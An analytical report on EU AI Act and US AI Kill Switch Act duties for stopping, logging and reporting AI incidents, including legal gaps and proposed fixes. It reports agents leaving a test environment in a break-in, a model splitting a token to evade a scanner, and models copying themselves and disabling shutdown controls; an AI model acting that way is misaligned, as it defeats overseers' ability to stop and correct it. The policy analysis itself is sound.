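OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own conditions for stopping and restarting. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for stopping certain AI systems, keeping their logs and reporting accidents, but most of these duties won't apply before December 2027. In the United States, a bill in Congress would let the government order a company to shut down a model. Neither the Act nor the bill includes a procedure for restarting a system.

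### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The act applies these duties only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness or running critical infrastructure. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift, and affect its safety. The invoice agent is in neither group, so the duties would not apply to it. Robotaxis are also largely exempt, because the act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle rules, which are supposed to adopt similar requirements later.

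The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the act, therefore postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 73, is in another chapter and already applies, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But it covers only providers of high-risk systems, and according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the postponed sections include nearly all the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A company whose hiring agent causes harm in early 2027 could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report the harm yet, though reporting it would be safer.

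Older systems get a longer exemption. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage thorough repairs after an incident, because a provider that redesigns an old system takes on every duty in the act, while one that makes a small patch may not.

A company that follows the EU's official "harmonised" standards can presume it complies with the parts of the act they cover. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research page last updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as finished and the rest as still in development.

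### What the duties leave open

The act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. In the hiring example, a software company is the provider and an employer is the deployer.

| Article | Whom it binds | What they have to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e), stopping | Provider | Give the deployer's supervising staff a way to intervene or to stop the system in a safe state | What a safe state is, and how quickly the system must reach it |
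| 12, recording | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life | Which events, except for remote biometric identification, and how to protect the records from changes |
| 19 and 26, keeping logs | Provider and deployer | Keep the logs under their control for as long as the system's purpose requires, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise | Who keeps the logs that another company holds |
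| 73, serious incidents | Provider | Report, investigate and correct | Whether a repair counts as altering the evidence |

The EU AI Act requires "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The act doesn't define a safe state. Suppose an employer stops the hiring agent after it has ranked 180 of 300 applicants. The program has halted, so on a narrow reading the provider has complied. But if a recruiter then invites the top ten people on the list, the other 120 are passed over without being ranked. In engineering, a safe state includes the system's surroundings, so by that meaning the software should also mark the list as incomplete and withhold it from the recruiter. The article doesn't require this, or a test of how long the stop takes, but a careful builder would do both.

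Some systems may not even need a stop button. The wording allows staff to "intervene" or to interrupt the system, and the provider must enable this only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The logging duties have a gap when several companies run one system. For the hiring system, the employer may hold the applications and scores, the software company the tool calls, and a model company the model's full reasoning. If the model company is neither the system's provider nor its deployer, Articles 19 and 26 don't require it to keep anything. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents depended on this kind of record. The software company should therefore store the reasoning itself or require the model company by contract to keep it. The six-month minimum is also short, given how long Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed.

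Article 73 defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists the reporting deadlines as 15 days in general, ten for a death, and two for the most widespread or disruptive cases. The first report can be incomplete. Most providers report to a national authority, but if one company provides both the hiring agent and the general-purpose model it runs on, that company reports to the EU's AI Office.

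On 26 September 2025, the European Commission announced draft guidance on these reports (*AI Act*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, 2025), but the draft still appears to be the only version. The draft notes that Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents with the models themselves, but it does not cover that duty (European Commission, 2025). OpenAI told the AI Office about its July break-in. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the act required a report in that case but may not require one for similar incidents in future.

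### Repairing, preserving and deleting

After an incident, the duties can conflict. Suppose the software company learns on Monday that an update has made the hiring agent penalize career breaks, so that it rejects many women returning from parental leave. If this breaches equality law, it is probably a serious incident. The company has to correct the fault and leave the system in a condition that investigators can use. On Wednesday, a rejected applicant asks the employer to delete her data.

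The European Commission's *Article 73* closely links the first two duties. The provider must investigate "without delay", and the investigation must include corrective action. But the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes "prior to informing the competent authorities of such action" (quoted by Freshfields). Since corrective action is part of the investigation, this restriction seems to cover repairs too.

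The bar is less strict than it first looks. The company has to inform the authorities before altering the system, but it doesn't have to wait for their permission. It can do so on the first day, with an incomplete report. The authorities may still want the faulty version weeks later, though, so the company should work on a copy:

1. On Monday, the employer stops the ranking and keeps new applications in a queue. People handle any that can't wait.
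2. The software company makes a sealed copy of the faulty version, its settings, its logs and the applications it ranked, using the forensic methods described earlier, and keeps it away from the repair team.
3. It informs the authority of the incident, the sealed copy and the repair it plans.
4. It repairs a second copy, tests it, and puts that one into service.
5. Investigators run the sealed version in isolation. The repaired version continues to rank applicants.

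This removes most of the conflict between the duties to repair and to preserve, because the company can repair one copy and preserve another. It works only if the company can copy everything that matters. A company that rents its model must ask the model company to keep that version available, or investigators will have the settings and logs but not the model.

The sealed copy makes the third duty harder to meet because it contains the applicant's CV. The AI Act, as amended, leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force for any personal data that companies handle under the act, so she keeps her GDPR rights. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data deleted, but two of its exceptions fit here. A company may keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

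The legal obligation is clearest when an authority has ordered the company to keep the data. The AI Office can now require operators of the systems it supervises to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance. Without such an order, the employer would probably rely on the exception for legal claims. This is plausible because rejected applicants may well sue.

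Both exceptions cover only what is necessary. The employer should delete the applicant's data from the live system and its mailing lists, unless another reason to keep the data applies there. In the sealed copy, it should replace any names investigators don't need with codes, restrict who can open the file, and set a date for deleting it. Within a month, it has to tell her what it has kept and why. She may prefer that it keep the record, because her claim could depend on it. The GDPR lets her ask the employer to store the data without otherwise using it.

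Deleting one person's file from a sealed archive would normally change the archive's hash and make the whole copy look altered. The company can avoid this by encrypting each applicant's file with a separate key before computing the hash, then destroying that key when the reason for keeping the file ends. Nobody can then read the file, but the archive and its hash stay the same. This is a reasonable way to delete the data only if no other copy of the key survives.

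### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. Lieu's full draft of 13 July has the same main terms as the introduced bill, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

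The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut it down altogether. The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving its work to a backup or an earlier version.

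A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that one had occurred, the Secretary could order a stop after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Department of Homeland Security would check compliance by audit, inspection or forensic review.

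Weights and telemetry are a good start, since together they might allow reruns like AISI's. But the draft doesn't define telemetry, set a period for keeping it, or mention the agent's files, its memory or the messages waiting in its queue. The duty to preserve also begins only with the order. If a company deletes logs after ten days and reports the incident on day fifteen, the record may be gone before the order arrives. The AI Act's six-month minimum has gaps, but it doesn't depend on somebody noticing the incident in time.

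Under the definition of a covered incident, harm counts only if it involves at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But concealing an action from a monitor or pursuing a goal the developer didn't intend counts regardless of the damage. If a customer's agent split an access token in two to get it past a scanner, as OpenAI's long-running model did, the company might have to report it.

However, the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have covered the incident that prompted it. The red-teaming exclusion arguably wouldn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the incident may still count as "other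 structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Extending the definition to tests that reach outside systems would close the gap.

The bill has no restart procedure. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and failure to answer counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Both routes let a company argue that the order was wrong, but a company that accepts the order and repairs the fault has no set way to show that the model is now safe. The Secretary could presumably lift the order, but the bill sets no condition or deadline for doing so, and the order has no expiry date.

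The penalties may also be too weak for the largest companies. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day. A system that earns the minimum of $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine gives its owner a strong reason to obey. If a system earns more than $7.3 billion a year, its daily revenue exceeds the maximum fine, and the government would have to rely on a court to enforce the order. The draft also excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A switch that fails in an emergency could fall under that exception unless the department's rules require regular tests.

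In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take office in January. Otherwise someone will have to reintroduce it.

### Should the law require a switch?

Supporters argue that no law currently ensures that a company can stop its own model. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one supporter expects the bill to work as a "braking system" that lets companies move faster, because customers with more at stake will trust agents that somebody can stop. That may be true of banks and hospitals, but a company that expects to win customers this way will build the switch without a law. The better argument for a law is that companies without that incentive may not build one. In July even OpenAI seems to have lacked a single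 switch that could stop every copy of a model. In *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on his office's site, Lieu argued that the matter was urgent because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation.

Some critics doubt that the switch would work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown controls. This is a reason to build the switch outside the model, but the bill doesn't require that. It requires a "technical capability" and treats interference with a shutdown as an incident to report afterwards. A company also couldn't stop copies of a model whose weights it has published, since those run on other people's machines. The bill leaves this problem to the department's rules.

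Others worry more about how the government might use the shutdown power than about the model itself. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that it could shut down AI "on a whim". This overstates the power, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred, and must act proportionately and report to Congress. But the safeguards are weak. The Secretary who issues the order also decides the first appeal, and a judge becomes involved only after that. The definition of an incident is broad enough to cover minor misbehaviour. Once there has been an incident, an order can also suspend particular accounts that the Secretary considers likely to break the law or merely the company's terms of service. A government could use this to cut off a newspaper or a political group while leaving the model running.

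An expiry date would limit this risk without slowing the first response. The Secretary could order a stop at once, but the order would lapse after, say, 14 days unless a court extended it. To get an extension, the government would have to state which condition the company still has to meet, which would also provide the missing restart procedure.

The switch is also a target for attackers, because anyone who steals its credentials can shut down a service that millions of people use. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would make this harder, though it would also slow the decision. Pausing a few suspicious accounts could still require only one person's approval.

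The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a stop could harm people who depend on the service. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of continuity for businesses that rely on these models. If a hospital uses one to sort urgent messages, a sudden stop could do more harm than the fault that prompted it. Under the bill, the department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, and it may require backups. But an emergency order has to be proportionate only to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and this requirement does not mention the harm that the stop itself would do.

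Congress could add that harm to the test. It could also require every covered company to have a tested fallback, such as an earlier version of the model or a reduced mode. The Secretary could then order the faulty version shut off, and the hospital could use the fallback. If no safe fallback exists, the hospital needs to know before an emergency so that it can keep enough people on duty to sort the messages by hand.
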